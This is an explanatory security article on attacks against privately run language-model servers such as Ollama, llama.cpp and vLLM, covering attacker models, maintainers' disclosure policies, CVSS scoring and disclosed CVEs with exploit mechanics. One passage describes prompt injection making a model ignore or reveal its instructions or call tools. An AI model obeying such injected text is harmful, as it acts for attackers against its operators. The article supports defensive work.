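# Malicious requests to privately run language model servers: who sends them and what they gain

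## How a model server handles a request, and what an attacker model contains

A model server is a program that loads a language model and answers requests received over a network interface. These may come from a chat window on the same computer, a colleague's script or a customer's application. Many people and organisations now run their own model servers. Ollama is a popular tool for running models on a personal computer, llama.cpp is a compact engine that includes a server, and vLLM serves many users at once using one or more graphics processors (GPUs).

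Whoever runs the program must also decide which senders to distrust. A malicious request carries a payload, which is content that serves the attacker. The payload may exploit a bug, or it may be an ordinary question from a stranger without permission to ask it. The harm it can do depends on which parts of the server handle it and who else relies on those parts.

### The path of one chat request

A client (any program that sends requests) first opens a network connection to the server's address and port. The sender controls when to connect, how many connections to open and when to drop them. The client then names an endpoint, a path on the server for one kind of request, such as generating text or listing models.

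The server then runs its access check, if it has one. Ollama's local interface requires no login. vLLM can require a key, but according to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only endpoints whose path begins with /v1, and at least one other endpoint runs the same text generation without it. A sender can therefore avoid the key check by choosing that endpoint's path.

The body of the request is JSON, a common text format for structured data. It holds the conversation and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The sender controls every field and its size, and labels each message with a role, often including the system role that applications use for their standing instructions. The server parses the JSON, then uses a chat template, which usually comes with the model, to join the messages into one string with markers that show the model where each speaker's turn begins. A tokeniser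 then cuts the string into tokens, the word fragments that the model reads as numbers. According to llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation*, that server does the parsing, templating and tokenising on a separate thread for each request, while a single thread runs the model for all requests.

If a message includes an image or a video, a media loader fetches and decodes it. In vLLM, the sender can supply a web address instead of a file, and the server then connects to that address. Without a list of allowed domains, the sender can make the server download a file large enough to exhaust its memory, or connect to an internal address that outsiders cannot reach, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the process that receives the web requests also loads the media.

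The prepared request joins a queue. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces what happens next in vLLM's code as of August 2025. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each pass through the model requires reading all its weights from memory. Servers therefore process many requests in each pass, which is called batching. A scheduler chooses the requests before every pass, so new ones can join while others are still being answered. Senders control how long their prompts are, when they submit them and whether they cancel, and all of these affect how long other users wait.

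While reading text, the model computes two sets of numbers for each token, keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. The KV cache stores them, so that the model need not reprocess earlier text. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens, and Gordic gives the size of a block in one layer of the model as

2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number).

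In a model with 32 layers and 8 heads of size 128 that stores each number in two bytes, a block occupies 65,536 bytes per layer, or 2 MiB over all layers. A prompt of 32,000 tokens fills 2,000 blocks, about 4 gigabytes. All requests share one pool of blocks, so a long prompt leaves less memory for other users' requests. When the pool has no free blocks, vLLM leaves new requests waiting or evicts a running one and later recomputes its cache.

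vLLM also reuses blocks between requests that begin with the same text, and this reuse makes the KV cache a prefix cache. To find matches, the server computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each full block:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tᵢ, m)

Here tᵢ stands for the 16 tokens of block i and m for optional extra data. Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. If a prompt of 1,000 tokens shares its first 960 with an earlier prompt, the model processes only the last 40. The answer starts sooner, and a sender who times it can learn that somebody has recently submitted the same opening. An operator can prevent matches between users by giving each user a different "salt", an extra value included in the first block's fingerprint. Prefix caching is on by default in vLLM.

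After each pass, the server has a score for every possible next token and samples a token using those scores. The sender sets how random the choice is and which strings end the answer. In vLLM, the sender can also switch off the model's end-of-answer signal or supply a grammar that the output must follow. A third-party library compiles the grammar, so one more parser processes the sender's text.

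A tool-call parser searches the output for structured instructions to run a function, such as a web search. The model writes these instructions, but the sender can steer it towards them. Usually the client's application runs the tool, though an operator can configure vLLM to call tool servers itself. The server converts the tokens back into text and returns it all at once or as a stream. Streaming lets the sender measure the server's load token by token. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, recovered prompts from the serving process's memory after it had finished answering, and also found desktop applications that kept prompts on disk.

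### Three other ways in

Chat is only part of what these programs offer. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, collected 158 endpoints from the documentation of 15 tools for self-hosted models. Of these, 23 generate text or chat, and 28 load, list, inspect or delete models. A management endpoint is one that changes the server instead of generating text. Ollama's management endpoints let a client download a model onto the server, send one from it to a registry elsewhere, or copy, create and delete models. An attacker who can reach these endpoints can do all of this without exploiting a bug, because the endpoints are designed to allow it.

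Attackers can also get in through the connections between the server's own processes. With four GPUs, vLLM typically runs as six processes: one receives web requests, one schedules them and manages the KV cache, and four operate the GPUs. Larger installations spread these processes across several machines, so their messages cross a network. vLLM's developers describe that traffic as insecure by default. It relies partly on a component of PyTorch, the underlying machine-learning library, that sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. One of this component's services can listen on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single machine. An attacker who reaches such a port bypasses the access check. The danger is greatest where the receiving process deserialises messages, rebuilding program objects from the bytes it receives, because some formats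 allow those bytes to run code.

Someone who supplies a model file may be able to attack a server without ever sending it a request. The file can contain settings, the tokeniser's vocabulary and the chat template as well as the weights, and the server parses all of this before the first user connects. Ibrahim and colleagues fed malformed files to the program that reads GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, and then let a tool mutate valid files for 24 hours. More than 12 million runs produced no crash, and no malformed file loaded. These results are reassuring about that program, but only for the inputs tested, and they do not cover a well-formed file whose weights or template make the model misbehave. Strangers who can reach a server's download endpoint can also choose which file it downloads.

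### Attacker models

Each of these entrances is a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted program. An attacker model has four parts: who could send hostile data across the boundary, what they can reach, what they can do there and what they want.

Ibrahim and colleagues model three attackers, each of whom wants to read somebody's prompts or compromise the program that holds them. The first is an unprivileged program running under the owner's account on the same computer, the second is a logged-in client who can use only the network interface, and the third supplies a model file. Fixing the problem of data left in memory would hinder the local program but not the supplier of the model file.

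An attacker model must also specify what the attacker can do. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, searched shared servers for bugs that valid requests can trigger. Their client controls the content, settings, timing and cancellation of its own requests, but it cannot pick a particular victim, see the server's internal state or dictate what wrong answer another user receives. If those limits were not stated, readers could mistake a bug that corrupts another user's output for a means of targeted theft, which Zhao and colleagues do not claim.

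*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) gives a complete attacker model. The attacker is one customer of a shared vLLM service who can reach only the public generation endpoint. They can send long prompts in a coordinated burst, open several accounts to get around per-account limits, and time the tokens that stream back. They know nothing about the server's internals, but they have trained their timing probe on matching hardware. Their goal is to slow down the other customers. Strict quotas for each real customer would weaken this attacker, as would fairer queuing. If the same person sent the same requests to a server that nobody else uses, there would be no other customers to slow down, and the only effect would be on the owner's electricity bill.

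### Four kinds of payload

Some payloads target the server's code by exploiting a mistake in a parser, a file path or a media loader, and may never reach the model. Most of these mistakes are familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories for software connected with language models, a wider group than servers alone, and found no kind of coding error peculiar to language models. Code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialisation 22 times each. Operators can therefore expect ordinary measures, such as installing updates promptly and restricting privileges, to reduce much of this risk.

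An attacker can also use a valid payload to tie up computing capacity. By default, vLLM lets the sender request up to 16,384 independent answers to one prompt. Its developers suggest a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services, because a very large number can exhaust memory and block other users. Ollama lets the sender keep a model in memory indefinitely and set the context size, which determines how much text the model can hold.

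Payloads aimed at the model's behaviour are text that tries to make the model ignore its instructions, reveal them or call a tool it should not. Their effect depends on what the operator has connected to the model. A model with no tools and no private text in its prompt can return little beyond unwanted output, whereas one that can run code could carry out the attacker's instructions. With such payloads, the attacker may not need to reach the server, because the owner's own application may pass the model a hostile web page or document, an attack known as prompt injection.

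The simplest payload is an ordinary prompt sent by someone who has no permission to use the server. A stranger asks for a translation or some code, and the request looks exactly like one from the owner. Content filtering cannot reliably tell the two apart, so the defence is to control who can connect and how much they can use. LLMjacking means using someone else's model server or model account without permission, and *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists it with credential theft as an attack on serving infrastructure.

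### Four deployments, and the setting that separates two of them

| Deployment | Intended users | Who can connect | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only server | One person | Programs on the same computer | Ollama on a laptop with its default settings |
| Exposed private server | Its owner | Anyone on the internet | The same program on a rented machine, open to all addresses |
| Shared internal server | Many authorised people or programs in one organisation | Machines on the organisation's network | vLLM on a company's GPU machine |
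| Multi-customer service | Customers who do not trust each other | Anyone with an account, and anyone who obtains a key | A paid text-generation service |

The difference between the first two can be a single line of configuration. Every server listens on a bind address. Ollama's default is 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach directly. If the owner changes the setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, the program listens on all of the computer's network interfaces. Owners have good reasons to do this, such as using the model from a phone. At home, the router will often still block connections from the internet, so only devices in the house gain access. On a rented machine with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can use the model without logging in.

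Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as public by default, which does not match the default in its current documentation. However, a server bound to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, can still be reached from the internet if a proxy or a tunnelling service such as ngrok forwards outside requests to it. Ibrahim and colleagues counted more than 32,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers in July 2026, regardless of how each was exposed.

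Loopback also does not keep out programs on the same computer, including the browser, which runs code from every site its user visits. Browsers and servers restrict which sites may communicate with local programs. An attacker can try to evade those restrictions through DNS rebinding, which makes a web page's domain name point to the visitor's own machine.

On a shared internal server, requests come from colleagues, their scripts and any malware on their computers. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, counts insiders as a threat to both on-premises and cloud models. A service with many customers has to assume that some of them are hostile, and batching and caching may put their requests alongside those of other customers.

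### What an attacker can gain

- Computing power is available from any server that accepts a stranger's prompt. If the owner has signed in to Ollama's cloud service, the local server also authenticates requests to the larger models there, so an intruder may be able to use the owner's account as well as the hardware.
- Credentials may lie in the server's settings or files. On a rented machine, SSRF can also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that may hand out access keys.
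- Stored text includes prompts, answers and the operator's standing instructions, whether in memory, in a cache or on disk. On a laptop it belongs to one person, and on a multi-customer service to many.
- The model itself is worth stealing if its weights are private, for instance because a company has trained it further on its own records. A copy of a freely downloadable model is worth almost nothing.
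- A foothold in the network follows when a payload runs code on the server. The attacker can then try other machines that trust it, which makes even an idle test server valuable inside a company.
- Disruption ranges from slower answers to deleted models. It costs the owner of a local-only server a restart or a fresh download, while an outage of a shared server stops everyone whose work depends on it.

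## What the software's makers assume about attackers

The developers of a model server decide which attackers it should withstand. Their decisions show in the default settings, the security policy and the bug reports they reject. An operator who gives access to people the developers didn't plan for has to add the missing protection, and the developers may not release a patch.

### What the projects state

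By default, Ollama listens on the loopback address and requires no login, which suits one person using one computer. According to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a report from the internet-scanning service LeakIX, the maintainers have made clear that they do not plan to add a login. The security policy shipped with Ollama 0.9.0 contains no attacker model. It gives an address for private reports and advises users to install updates, secure access to hosted instances and watch for unusual activity. Ollama's documentation includes a sample configuration for Nginx, a web server that can forward requests to another program. The sample forwards every path and has no login step, so an owner who copied it unchanged to a public machine would expose the management endpoints as well as the chat. Intel's model server also leaves security to its operators. According to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*,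 it has no access restrictions or encryption of its own, and operators should use a firewall or container network settings instead.

vLLM's developers expect many users and sometimes many machines, and they are more explicit. vLLM's guide tells operators to block every incoming connection except those to the port that takes web requests, and to put machines that share a model on an isolated network. Even on that one open port, a client without the API key can run the model through six endpoints outside the protected path, and can pause generation for everybody. If the operator has left development mode on, the same client can run internal commands on the engine. The developers therefore recommend a reverse proxy, a program that stands in front of the server, forwards only the endpoints on a list, and does its own authentication and rate limiting.

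vLLM's developers also rank flaws by effect. According to their policy, they fix critical and high-severity flaws in a private copy of the code and coordinate with selected organisations before publishing. They fix moderate and low-severity flaws in public, on the grounds that these do not let an attacker run code or take a significant amount of data. vLLM lists side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing, among the issues that often score below 4.0 on the ten-point CVSS scale. That ranking makes sense for a company whose staff share one server. A service with many customers might rank the same leak much higher, because it could expose one customer's text to another.

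PyTorch's developers are the bluntest. They left authorisation out of the distributed features that vLLM uses between its processes, for speed, so the network is the only access control. They warn in their policy that anyone on the same network can run any code they choose, with all the rights of the account that started the program.

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* deals with four kinds of distrust:

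- Users should run models from unknown developers only in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine.
- They should isolate the model when its inputs are untrusted, and check those inputs first, because the libraries that convert images and audio vary in how safe they are.
- On an untrusted network they should not use llama-server at all, nor the component that spreads a model over several machines.
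- Where several tenants share hardware, the operator must keep them apart and limit how much each can use.

The maintainers also say they do not consider any of these topics vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Read strictly, this leaves the operator to deal with a stranger's attack on an exposed llama-server.

### How llama.cpp narrowed its definition

Until January 2026, llama.cpp's maintainers asked people to report any other vulnerability privately and to allow at least 90 days for a fix. On 11 January they merged a change recorded as "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability", and a second one that spelled out the consequences for the server. The revised policy covers the core library, the tools for its model-file format, and the server with four exceptions: the web interface, experimental features, features not recommended for untrusted environments, and bugs that can lead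 to denial of service. The maintainers want flaws in the excluded parts reported as ordinary public issues. They now also require a working demonstration and reject reports written entirely by AI. Previously, they accepted AI-generated reports if the sender disclosed the use of AI and reviewed the result by hand.

The maintainer who wrote both changes, known as ngxson, explained the second in llama.cpp's public discussion. The project planned to support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, by letting the server start tool programs on the user's machine and relay the web interface's traffic to other sites. These functions are unsafe on a public server but useful to somebody who runs llama-server and its web page as a desktop application, and ngxson did not want them reported as vulnerabilities. The security programme for the server, ngxson wrote, "should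 only target use case of public network deployment". ngxson gave an example of a bug that was still covered, which Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026) describes as memory corruption from an unchecked number in a completion request.

Another contributor, ServeurpersoCom, wanted to leave the relaying to established web servers such as Apache or Nginx. ngxson objected that nobody would configure those for a desktop program, and suggested that the server could instead require an API key whenever it listens beyond the loopback address. ServeurpersoCom answered that a key cannot match the login checks, rate limits, encryption and logs that Apache or Nginx provide, and that one of the two becomes mandatory once the server listens beyond loopback. ServeurpersoCom approved the change anyway.

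Workload probably mattered too. Volunteers maintain llama.cpp, and their rule on AI-written reports suggests they were receiving many. Other projects had the same problem. In a mailing-list exchange with Greg (2026), the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of vulnerability reports from researchers using language models.

Critics can point out that the policy advises against running llama-server on an untrusted network and excludes that topic from its definition of a vulnerability, yet ngxson regards public deployment as the only use of the server that the programme should cover. A researcher with a serious server bug could cite either passage.

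In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe reporting flaws in llama.cpp from July 2025 onwards. The maintainers closed several of the reports without a fix. They closed one six days before the policy was narrowed, so the new wording cannot be the whole explanation. They closed another, about memory safety in the server, around May 2026. The researchers then obtained ten CVE numbers, the public identifiers for disclosed flaws, through the security company VulnCheck. When they checked again on 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched.

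Excluding a component also means that attackers can learn of its flaws as early as the maintainers do. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, July 2026) showed that a malicious link could make the web interface submit a message of the attacker's choosing. If the owner has enabled tools and allowed them to run without confirmation, the message can lead to shell commands. Corona reported the flaw as a public issue, as the project's instructions ask. One bug hunter reports in *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation* that the project has since switched off private reporting altogether and wants fixes submitted as public patches, but this rests on that person's account alone.

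### Asking what the attacker gains

Security teams often judge an attack by whether it gives the attacker anything they did not already have, which helps make sense of these exclusions. If the owner of a computer can make llama-server start a program, they gain nothing, since they could have started it themselves. Whether an attacker gains anything depends on their starting point, and "localhost" covers several very different ones.

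Malware already running under the owner's account can usually read the owner's files, copy the models, record what the owner types and stop the server. It gains almost nothing from a bug that lets it run code inside a server under the same account. Such a bug is more useful if the server runs under a separate account with greater privileges, or if the malware is in a sandbox and the server is outside it. The bug may also expose prompts from conversations that ended before the malware arrived. Malware can record later conversations without the bug, but the earlier prompts may survive only in the server's memory, where Ibrahim and colleagues found such text.

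On a shared laboratory computer, the operating system stops one user from reading another's private files, but any account's programs can normally connect to the loopback address. A server without a login therefore gives a second user access to the first user's models and management endpoints, with no bug involved. If the server also has a bug that lets the second user run code through it, they can get the first user's files as well. Under the test, this is a real vulnerability even though no packet leaves the machine.

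A malicious web page can gain the most, despite starting with very little access. The browser keeps the page's code away from the visitor's files and restricts what it can read from other addresses. If the page gets a request through to the local server, it may be able to use the model for free. If that request exploits a bug that lets it run code, the page can do whatever the user's account can do. Corona's link requires even less access, because the attacker only supplies an address for the victim to open. An API key doesn't prevent this attack, because the victim's browser has already stored the key.

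When developers exclude flaws because a feature is for local use only, their reasoning is sound for attacks by malware in the owner's account but not for attacks by a web page.

Denial-of-service bugs should also be judged by whether they give an attacker a new ability. Malware that can already stop the server gains nothing from a bug that crashes it, but a customer of a shared server who is only allowed to generate text could use one to interrupt everyone else. The bug hunter who reported the end of private disclosure had found that a 96-byte model file makes llama.cpp's loader abort, and argued that such a file could take down a whole service that loads models supplied by its customers.

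### One bug, three severity scores

CVSS scores have the same dependence built in. Take a bug that gives an attacker full control of the server's data and operation, needs no special conditions and no action by a victim, and does not spread beyond the vulnerable component. Version 3.1 of the scale adds two parts and rounds the sum up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

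Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high loss counts as 0.56, and this bug causes a high loss of all three, so its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873 wherever the attacker is. AV is the attack vector, or how close the attacker must be. AC is attack complexity (0.77 when low), PR is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and UI is whether a victim must do something (0.85 if not).

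| Who can reach the bug | AV | PR | Exploitability | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any internet user | 0.85 | 0.85 (none) | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |
| Anyone on the adjacent network, such as the same Wi-Fi | 0.62 | 0.85 (none) | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| Someone with an ordinary account on the machine | 0.55 | 0.62 (low) | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |

The code is identical in all three rows. Changing a bind address or a firewall rule can move a server from one row to another, so whoever assigns the published score has to assume a deployment. A flaw that works through a malicious web page also gets 8.8, because the attacker is remote but the victim must act, which lowers the user interaction (UI) value to 0.62. GitHub's *GHSA-8wwf-w4qm-gpqr*, an advisory for llama.cpp, has these ratings.

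Assessors made opposite assumptions about the attacker for two closely related flaws in llama.cpp's model-file reader. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the first as reachable over the network with no action by the user. A later flaw bypassed the fix, and the record at the monitoring company Intruder rates it as local and requiring the user's participation. The scores, 8.9 for the first and 7.8 for the second, are not directly comparable because the first uses version 4.0 of the severity scale. Either assumption can be right, since a stranger may be able to make an exposed server fetch a hostile file, while on a laptop the owner usually has to choose it.

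The scores also differ less than the danger does. From the first row to the last, the number of possible attackers falls from everyone online to perhaps a few colleagues, but the score falls by only two points. CVSS is designed to measure severity, not the likelihood of an attack. Operators can use its optional environmental ratings to recalculate the score for their own installation. The 7.8 score is for an attacker with a separate account on the machine, so it does not fit a laptop with only one account.

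### Threat models that vary with the scenario

*LLM in the Middle*, an academic review that draws on 198 works about attacks and defences, tries to account explicitly for how a model is deployed. It classifies systems by use, such as a chatbot, an application with a built-in model, or an agent. It also classifies them by design choices, including where prompts come from, which resources the model can use, and whether the infrastructure is shared. It then rates the severity of each threat and lists the scenarios where that threat applies, so that people with limited resources can decide what to defend first.

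For someone running a model server, the design choices are more useful than the intended use. A chatbot on a laptop and one sold to the public have the same use, but almost every attacker of the public one depends on shared infrastructure or on prompts from strangers. "Shared infrastructure" is still a broad category. It includes both colleagues on a company server and rival customers of a paid service, though only the rivals have an obvious reason to attack each other. The narrower threat models by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues are easier to check against a particular installation because they define what each attacker can send and observe, but each covers only a few kinds of attack.

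### The dispute over trusted networks

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability is hardest to settle when only machines on a supposedly trusted network can reach it. The best-known case is Ray, Anyscale's framework for spreading computing jobs over a cluster of machines. Anyone who can reach Ray's job-submission interface can run code on the cluster. A CVE entry for this appeared in November 2023, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives it 9.8, the score in the top row of the table above. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the entry "Disputed" and records Anyscale's position that Ray is "not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

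Judged by what the sender gains, Anyscale's position is right up to a point. Ray exists to run code that its users submit, so someone with permission to submit jobs gains nothing by submitting one. The problem is a missing login rather than a faulty line of code. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale chose not to release an immediate fix. It advised operators to isolate their clusters and, if people outside need Ray's dashboard, to put a proxy that requires a login in front of it.

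Many operators did not do so. Researchers at the security company Oligo found clusters that attackers had taken over to mine cryptocurrency, and named the campaign ShadowRay. The first miner they noticed dated from 21 February 2024, TechTarget reported. The affected address had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, so the intrusion may have begun before the CVE existed. Wiz puts the number of compromised clusters in the hundreds. A later campaign turned Ray servers into a self-spreading botnet. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* reports more than 230,000 exposed servers, though far fewer may have been compromised.

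Critics accept that Ray has to run code but object to its default settings. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, argued that an interface without authentication could at least refuse connections from outside its immediate subnet until the operator allowed them. Because the CVE is disputed, operators who patch by working through a list of CVEs will also find no fixed version to install. Anyscale has since partly addressed the criticism by adding a token-based login, which customers can turn on from version 2.52.0.

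The critics have the stronger argument about defaults. Anyscale accurately described Ray's intended use, but the intrusions show that a sentence in the documentation did not keep Ray on private networks. A login or a narrower bind address would have inconvenienced legitimate users little.

PyTorch's developers faced the same objection and largely prevailed. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* preserves a report, rated 9.8, that PyTorch's remote-call framework runs code from messages it receives. The publisher withdrew the advisory because it "describes known functionality". Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* records that Debian's security team called a similar report a non-issue, citing PyTorch's documentation, but the page still lists every packaged version as vulnerable. vLLM's case was handled in a third way. Its developers tell operators to isolate traffic between machines, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016*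 (2026), scored 7.5, still treats as a flaw a vLLM socket for that traffic that listened on every network interface. The advisory gave operators a specific flaw to act on without requiring the developers to promise that the traffic would be safe on an exposed network.

Attacks can also come from inside a trusted network. Malware on an employee's laptop can reach whatever the laptop can. vLLM's developers describe a less familiar route in their notes on an optional demonstration tool that runs code written by the model. The code runs in a container with no network isolation by default, and hostile text in a prompt can influence what the model writes. That code may be able to connect to PyTorch's unprotected internal ports, even on a network that outsiders cannot reach directly.

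## Disclosed flaws that an ordinary request can reach

An outsider who cannot reach those internal ports may still be able to send a prompt. Researchers have found flaws, mostly in vLLM, at many of the steps that handle a prompt, from the chat template to the tool-call parser. vuln.today's *Vllm*, a page that summarises CVE records, listed 113 for vLLM by late October 2026, although some concern model files or internal connections.

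### Who can send a request

Many of these records assume that the attacker holds a valid API key. That is a weak barrier in vLLM, which requires no key by default and, when one is set, checks it on only some endpoints. According to the Nixpkgs security tracker, which follows flaws in a large collection of Linux packages, clients could also use the protected endpoints without the key in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, because of how vLLM relied on the underlying web-server software. For those versions, "authenticated user" in an advisory effectively means anyone who can connect.

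Before version 0.32.0, vLLM's default settings also allowed code from any website to call the server and read its answers (CVE-2026-115917). According to vuln.today, if the owner had not set a key, a malicious page open in the owner's browser could list the models, run prompts and use up GPU time. The page could send the same payloads as any other client.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program written in Jinja, a language with loops and arithmetic. If the operator has not fixed a template at startup, vLLM may accept one from the sender. It runs the template in a sandbox, but in versions 0.19.0 to 0.31.x the sandbox did not limit how long a template ran or how much text it produced. By default a single worker renders all templates, so a template that never finishes blocks chat for everyone on that copy of the server until somebody restarts it. A template can also fill the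 memory until the operating system kills the process. vuln.today gives this flaw, CVE-2026-115911, a score of 6.5 and reports that the sender needs a valid credential. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.32.0.

Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025121147* describes an earlier case of resource exhaustion through templates in requests and lists release 0.11.0 as the update. GCVE (2025) records another denial-of-service flaw, CVE-2025-62426, in the field that passes arguments to a template. vLLM has a setting that should reject templates sent in requests by default, but from version 0.16.0 until 0.32.0, one endpoint accepted them even with that default in place. Operators who set their own template at startup were not exposed to these templates.

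An owner who is the only person sending requests has no reason to hang their own server. But a downloaded model can also contain a hostile template, which the owner's first ordinary chat would run.

### Tokenising, and Cyera's audit of llama.cpp

After the template joins the messages, the tokeniser looks up pieces of text in the model's vocabulary. In llama-server, that lookup can read memory the server has already released. Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera found this flaw during the llama.cpp audit they published in August 2026. They concentrated on the places where Android apps, network requests and model files pass data to llama.cpp's C++ code, in which programmers must release memory by hand.

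Two of the audit's ten flaws, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, are in llama-server, and a remote sender can trigger them by timing requests. Both score 9.2 on version 4.0 of the severity scale. Another flaw affects Android apps built on llama.cpp's sample code. If the user leaves the chat while the model is working, one thread frees memory that another is still using, and prompts of a suitable length can help refill that memory with the attacker's data. Tokarev and Itach used this to run code within an app. Other flaws in the audit need something a prompt doesn't supply, such as a saved model state from an untrusted source.

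The two server flaws matter only if the operator has turned on an option that unloads the model after a set number of idle seconds. They work as follows:

1. A request arrives, and a worker thread confirms that the model is loaded.
2. The worker gives up its lock and parses the body of the request.
3. The idle timer runs out during the parsing, and the main thread frees the model.
4. The worker, which still has the vocabulary's old address, reads whatever now occupies that memory.

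A sender can widen the gap by sending a large request body, and can try to fill the freed memory with text from other requests. The second CVE covers endpoints that use the vocabulary outside the main queue, such as those for tokenising text or reranking documents, where the gap is easier to hit.

On Linux, roughly one attempt in a hundred made the server read from an address that the researchers had chosen, and they stopped at that point. To run code, an attacker would also have to work out where the program sits in memory and build a fake vocabulary that survives the tokeniser's later reads. On macOS the method is much harder. On version 3.1 of the scale the two flaws score 8.1. That is the result for a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with no login but high attack complexity (AC = 0.44):

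5.873 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 8.094, rounded up to 8.1

The score allows for an attacker taking over the server, but the researchers demonstrated only a crash and a controlled read. The crash alone would interrupt a shared service.

llama.cpp's developers introduced the faulty code in December 2025, and it was still there on 1 June 2026. The researchers have published their own patches. Operators can also avoid both flaws by leaving the unloading option off. On a local-only server, the likeliest consequence is a rare crash when one of the owner's own requests happens to arrive at the wrong moment.

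### Prompt embeddings

vLLM can accept embeddings in place of text, which lets a client skip the tokeniser. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's first layer. The client sends them as a serialised tensor, an array of numbers packed into bytes.

This gives the sender more influence over memory than text does. When text arrives, the server measures it and allocates the space itself. A serialised tensor comes with its own description of its shape and layout, and the receiving program builds an object to match. The layout can be sparse, which means that the tensor lists only the non-zero values and the position of each. To turn a one-dimensional sparse tensor into an ordinary array, the program reserves space for n numbers and writes each value to

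address = start of the array + position × bytes per number

This is safe only if every position is at least 0 and less than n. The sender supplies both the positions and the values, so without a check they can choose where the server writes and what it writes there. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* lists this flaw under "write-what-where condition", among other classes. Such a write usually crashes the program, but a carefully placed one can make it run code the attacker chose.

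PyTorch can check the positions but skips this check by default for speed. vLLM loaded the tensor in a restricted mode that limits what kinds of object the bytes can create but does not check positions either. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), which reproduces vLLM's advisory, PyTorch 2.8.0 introduced the unchecked default, which would mean vLLM became unsafe through an update to a library it depends on. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a follow-up advisory, instead dates that default to around version 2.0, which would mean vLLM never had the protection.

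CVE-2025-62164 affects vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. Anyone who can use the completions endpoint can crash the server and potentially run code on it. The advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker has an account, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the path as unauthenticated. Whether an attacker needs credentials depends on whether the operator has set an API key.

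Repairing the flaw took three attempts:

- Version 0.11.1 added a switch for prompt embeddings and left it off by default. This protected most servers, but those that turned the feature on were as vulnerable as before.
- Version 0.13.0 added the missing check on positions.
- Version 0.26.0 closed a way around that check. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) explains that PyTorch's check is a single on-off setting for the whole process. If one chat request contains two embeddings, the server loads them at the same time, and the first to finish can switch the check off before the second has loaded.

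The last of these flaws has a lower score, 6.3, because its record lists only a limited loss of availability. That score may understate the risk to operators who have turned embeddings on, because the malformed tensor reaches the same conversion step that the 2025 advisory linked to possible code execution.

This class hardly matters when the owner is the only sender, because the owner can already run code on the machine and few people will have turned the feature on. It does matter if an application accepts tensors from other people and forwards them.

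### Images, video and audio

Media decoders are the riskiest part of the request path for a server that only its owner uses, because people often give a model files that somebody else made. For example, the owner may ask for a description of a picture from the web, and a stranger may have written every byte of that picture.

A small image file can take up a large amount of memory when opened. A single-colour image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels fits into less than ten megabytes as a file but takes up 7.5 gigabytes in memory, at three bytes per pixel. Pillow, the Python library that vLLM uses to open images, has a size limit to stop such files. The code for a family of vision models called Nemotron-VL switched that limit off as it loaded (CVE-2026-116177). Because the limit is a single setting for the whole process, this removed it for every image the process opened afterwards. Ferris (2026) reports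 in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that the flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and lets a sender without a login exhaust the server's memory. Only servers that load the Nemotron-VL code are exposed.

Video and audio have similar problems because requests can include settings for how the server should decode them. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* reports that adding 74 bytes of settings to a request raised peak memory from 2,271 to 13,629 MiB on a server running one of the Qwen vision models. The request went to the tokenising endpoint, which does not require a key. vLLM's developers fixed this in version 0.30.0.

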